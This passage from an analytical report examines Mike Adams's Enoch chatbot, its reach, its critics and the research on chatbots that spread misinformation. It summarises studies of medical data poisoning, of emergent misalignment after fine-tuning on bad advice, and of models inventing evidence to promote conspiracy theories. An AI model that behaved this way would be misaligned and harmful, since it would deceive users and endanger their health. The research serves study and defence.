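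Adams had promised the next model for early 2026, but there is no clear sign that it appeared. In mid-April 2026 the page for the existing download still carried a promise that more models would follow. He may have released the new one elsewhere or under another name, or the work may have gone into the index.

By November 2026 Adams had returned to the ambition he announced in 2023 of replacing Google. Natural News' *This Friday, Most Search Engines Become Obsolete* (2026) presents BrightKB.com as free, open-source and locally run, with release planned for 27 November. Three weeks earlier, Natural News' *We Built Brighteon for Free Speech* (2026) had announced that Adams had to shrink Brighteon, his video site, for it to survive. Adams now has a financial reason to prefer local software, as well as his older worry about censorship. A program on a user's own computer costs him almost nothing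 after the download, while he has to pay for a free website for as long as people use it.

### How many people use it

The few published figures cover only downloads. In mid-April 2026, the official model card, Consumer Wellness Center's *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m*, showed 734 downloads in the previous month. An undated page for the copy that etemiz posted as *Mistral Nemo 12B CWC Enoch 251014 GGUF* showed 116 downloads in a month.

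These numbers are small for a publisher whose main Facebook page once had more than 3 million followers. They probably understate the model's reach, because they leave out preinstalled copies and any downloads that Adams hosts on his own sites. But downloads don't equal users, since a person may download the file several times, or try it once and delete it.

Far more people have probably used Enoch through a website, which requires no technical skill and no 7-gigabyte download. Adams gave no visitor numbers for Brighteon.AI or BrightU.AI in his launch posts or later announcements. Such numbers would also exclude people who read Enoch's text in an article or a social media post. Adams hoped that alternative media would use Enoch to write both.

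## What critics said, and what tests of similar chatbots show

Press criticism of Adams's models began before Enoch opened. In June 2025 the Australian news site Crikey reported that conspiracy theorists were holding long conversations with chatbots to "prove" their beliefs, then posting the transcripts to win over others. Some had trained their own chatbots, including Neo (under the name Neo-LLM). Futurism, Vice and Greece Fact Check retold the story.

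The retellings differ on who trained the model. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, credits "a Texan anti-vaxxer" without naming him. VICE names Adams as the creator. Kremidas-Courtney's Greece Fact Check article, *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, says that Adams's supporters trained it and, a few paragraphs later, that Adams released it. Adams's nonprofit released Neo and he described the training himself, so the "supporters" were probably the people working for him.

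None of the three writers describes asking Neo a question, but Kremidas-Courtney writes that it never corrects a falsehood. Adams's published samples from Enoch make that believable for leading prompts, but the claim that it never does so needs testing. Tangermann is more careful about the model's reach, reporting that its promotional videos had tens of thousands of views but that the number of downloads was unclear.

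Tangermann and Kremidas-Courtney mention a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder whom police shot dead after he became obsessed with ChatGPT. His death is a reason to worry about chatbots in general, but it isn't evidence against Neo, which he wasn't using.

Gorski's 2023 criticism on Respectful Insolence was mostly about Adams's data. Later critics focus more on the effects on users. They rely on testable claims that such a chatbot changes beliefs, that false training material does wide damage, and that the resulting chatbot is worse than an ordinary one.

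### Can a chatbot talk people into a conspiracy theory?

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the best-known experiment on chatbots and conspiracy theories. Believers who talked to a chatbot that argued against their theory lowered their belief in it by about 20% on average. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether chatbots could also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories.

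In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Afterwards they rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
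|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of these models could promote a theory roughly as well as they could rebut one. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which standard GPT-4o invented evidence for it. In the first experiment, people also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the rebutting model's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoting model.

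The damage was reversible, at least straight away. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant worried about chemtrails finished at 10%. But participants learned immediately that the model had misled them, which is unlikely to happen to someone who uses Enoch at home.

The critics are therefore right that a chatbot can do this. It is less clear how far the result applies to Enoch. The participants were undecided, whereas people who visit a site run by Adams presumably often agree with him already, and someone already at 95 out of 100 can't move much higher. Enoch is also much smaller than the models in the experiments and may be less persuasive. The people most at risk are probably users' undecided relatives and friends who receive its answers second-hand, but the experiments did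 not test whether forwarded answers persuade people.

The experiments also measured what people would post. After people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 arguing for a theory, the share willing to post in favour of it rose by 8.8 percentage points, and even that could have been chance. Across all the models, arguing against a theory cut the share by 23.9 points. Undecided people seem more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe. But Adams's hope of supplying text to alternative media doesn't depend on undecided people, because the writers there have already made up their minds.

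The accuracy instruction is the most hopeful result, but it probably wouldn't work on Enoch. It cut the promoting effect by about two-thirds because GPT-4o could tell fairly well which claims were false and avoid them. Adams's training changes which claims the model treats as true, so a model trained to treat the claim that vaccines contain graphene oxide as true can still repeat it when told to be accurate.

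But people can do this kind of harm without Enoch. The researchers got Claude, Gemini and Grok to promote conspiracy theories just by writing instructions, without the $2 million that Adams says he spent. But when they told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

### Does false health content do wider damage?

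In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding false medical text to a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

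Adams fine-tunes on a set chosen to disagree with mainstream medicine, so the effect on health answers should be much larger than that of a trace of misinformation hidden in a large amount of ordinary text. The experiment arguably gives more reason to worry about ChatGPT and its rivals, whose makers train them on the open web, where Natural News has been publishing for two decades.

The unchanged test scores matter more for Enoch because they show that a model can do well on a general benchmark and still give dangerous advice about insulin. A good score from Adams's group would therefore not prove that Enoch is safe. Alber and colleagues offer a better check, which compares a model's medical statements with a database of known relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, although about a fifth of its alarms were false.

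In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure computer code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as "emergent misalignment". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each area. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 other prompts.

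The copies trained on correct answers stayed normal. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, which the researchers defined as malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. One copy, trained only on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

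Bad medical advice has since become standard training data in this research. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues that used it, and reports that the effect recurs across model families, even when training changes the parameters only in a very restricted way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time (360 of 1,344 answers). Its finance and sports counterparts did so 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, so the effect does not seem to be specific to medical advice.

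The 26.8% figure is not a reliable estimate for Enoch, because the wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' main experiments came from a language model told to be wrong. Most of the people whose writing Adams used presumably meant what they wrote, and some of it, on diet or exercise for example, must be right. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the fraction of wrong answers in the training data. When people had written the text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Enoch probably falls between the model-written and human-written cases, since another model seems to have turned its human texts into question-and-answer pairs.

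The same researchers split GPT-4o's internal activity into components and found one, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned copy. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Apparently, learning to give harmful advice makes a model resemble the kind of character who would give it. The typical Natural News author is a health writer who thinks officials lie, so training on such articles might make Enoch distrust officials on unrelated subjects without making it malicious. This is a guess, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* mentions a similar drift in models that learned facts from one century and then reasoned as if they were living in it.

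Nobody appears to have published a test of Enoch for emergent misalignment. A researcher could easily run one by giving the 44 prompts to Enoch and to Mistral Nemo several times each and comparing the answers. If Enoch did turn out to be malicious, fixing it might also be easy, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore the copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code. Such examples would presumably not change Enoch's opinions on vaccines.

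### Are ordinary chatbots any better?

The closest thing to Enoch that journalists have examined is Uncensored AI, an unrelated chatbot that Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded in Omaha in 2023. In *Uncensored AI*, a June 2026 Euronews article, Thomas and Schumann describe their own tests and an investigation by NewsGuard, which rates news websites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard found influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X sharing the chatbot's answers, including a claim that Israeli agents had killed the activist Charlie Kirk.

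When the Euronews journalists asked Uncensored AI whether the Holocaust was real, it called the Holocaust a lie. The question was neutral, so the chatbot was not just accepting a user's premise. It also called people who disagreed "sheep", which suggests that someone gave it a character to play as well as removing its refusals. But it sometimes answered the same question more thoughtfully, and Thomas and Schumann give no failure rate.

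NewsGuard regularly tests about ten mainstream chatbots on false claims from the news, and their failure rates are not low. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covers the August 2025 round, which used neutral questions, leading prompts and requests from people trying to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated false claims more than a third of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20% a month earlier, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported more than 28% for January 2026. The January round used only ten claims, so a couple of hard ones can change the result a lot.

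NewsGuard also has a product to sell, a chatbot it launched in June 2026 for $6 a month. It advertised the chatbot by saying that the leading models spread false claims 35% of the time (NewsGuard, 2026).

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and NPR graded the answers. Six chatbots with internet access answered a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative in July 2026. They debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context, and NPR did count partly correct answers as failures.

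Chatbots did worse in other tests. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models, even on claims it had already written about. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six commercial chatbots became much less reliable on current news when the prompts were imperfect. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with illogical requests about drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they had the information needed to identify the mistake.

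For an audit published in *Just Asking Questions* (2026), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots' safeguards were selective, and FitzGerald wrote in an article about the work that some chatbots encouraged the conversation. The audit is best read as a record of earlier chatbots, because it included ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced.

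None of this gives a fair comparison with Enoch, and testing Enoch on NewsGuard's questions wouldn't either. Those questions concern recent news, so the offline version of Enoch would fail many of them because the events came after its training. Questions about long-standing health claims would be fairer, provided Enoch's base model, Mistral Nemo, was tested on them too, since some of Enoch's mistakes may come from Nemo. Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat, repeated falsehoods half the time when NewsGuard tested it on state-sponsored disinformation about the 2026 Iran war, though it is a newer product than Nemo.

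Even so, Enoch is very likely worse than the mainstream chatbots on vaccines. Their makers treat false answers as faults and try to fix them. Microsoft, for instance, stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it. Adams, by contrast, published Enoch's false claims about Covid vaccines to promote it.

### Adams's complaint about slant

Adams would answer that mainstream models are slanted too, and some evidence supports this. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which chatbots checked claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The sources the chatbots cited leaned left overall, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. The researchers could not tell whether the models, their search tools or the supply of articles caused this. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources credible,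 though Adams would be unlikely to accept its ratings as neutral.

Tests of voting advice gave more mixed results. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes two British tests of five chatbots each. In one, three chatbots declined to recommend a party, Perplexity suggested the Liberal Democrats, and Grok suggested Reform, a party of the populist right. In the other, by the BBC, ChatGPT suggested Labour or the left-wing Plaid Cymru, and Grok again suggested Reform. The tests were small, but their results fit badly with Adams's view that one hidden controller runs mainstream AI.

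NPR cites a study in Nature in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers put this down to the government's control of the Chinese media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Adams is therefore right that whoever controls the supply of text can influence a model.

But a political lean is a different fault from a factual error. A chatbot that cites too many left-leaning newspapers may give a poor account of a tax debate and still be right about what is in a vaccine. Someone worried about slant would do better to put the same question to ChatGPT and Grok and read the sources where their answers differ than to switch to Enoch, which has a much stronger slant than either.

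### Should the law treat such models as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including those meant to influence elections. Kremidas-Courtney, a fellow at the European Policy Centre, argues that a conspiracy chatbot can escape this category because its maker can claim a neutral or educational purpose. He wants regulators to look instead at what the system does and the data it was trained on, and to carry out audits and trace the data's origin themselves. He also wants such chatbots to disclose their bias and show users other points of view.

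He is right that a maker's stated purpose is a weak test. The category would also matter for a free download, because the Act exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk. But training data is also an awkward test, because mainstream models were trained on plenty of conspiracy articles too. A regulator would have to ask how much of the data is false and how it affects the answers.

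That means somebody has to decide what is false, and official bodies make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated that Covid was not airborne, and it later changed its position. A regulator enforcing that statement would have punished the chatbots that were right. A list of banned falsehoods also wouldn't catch everything. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by about 11 points, because the model could select true facts and leave out the context.

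A rule that made Adams publish his training sources and the results of a standard safety test would avoid much of this problem, because officials would not have to rule on every claim. FitzGerald, in *Do generative AI chatbots keep us safe from conspiracy theories?*, proposes something similar for the large companies: regulators should either ensure that training is transparent or keep chatbots off the market until they pass safety checks. Adams would also find it harder to call the rule censorship if it covered everyone.

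Such a rule could apply to websites that serve European users, Hugging Face's download page and companies that sell devices with the model installed, which would probably cover most of Enoch's users. It could not affect the copies people already have, and anyone with the file could pass it on. Adams, who works from Texas, could also block European visitors rather than comply.
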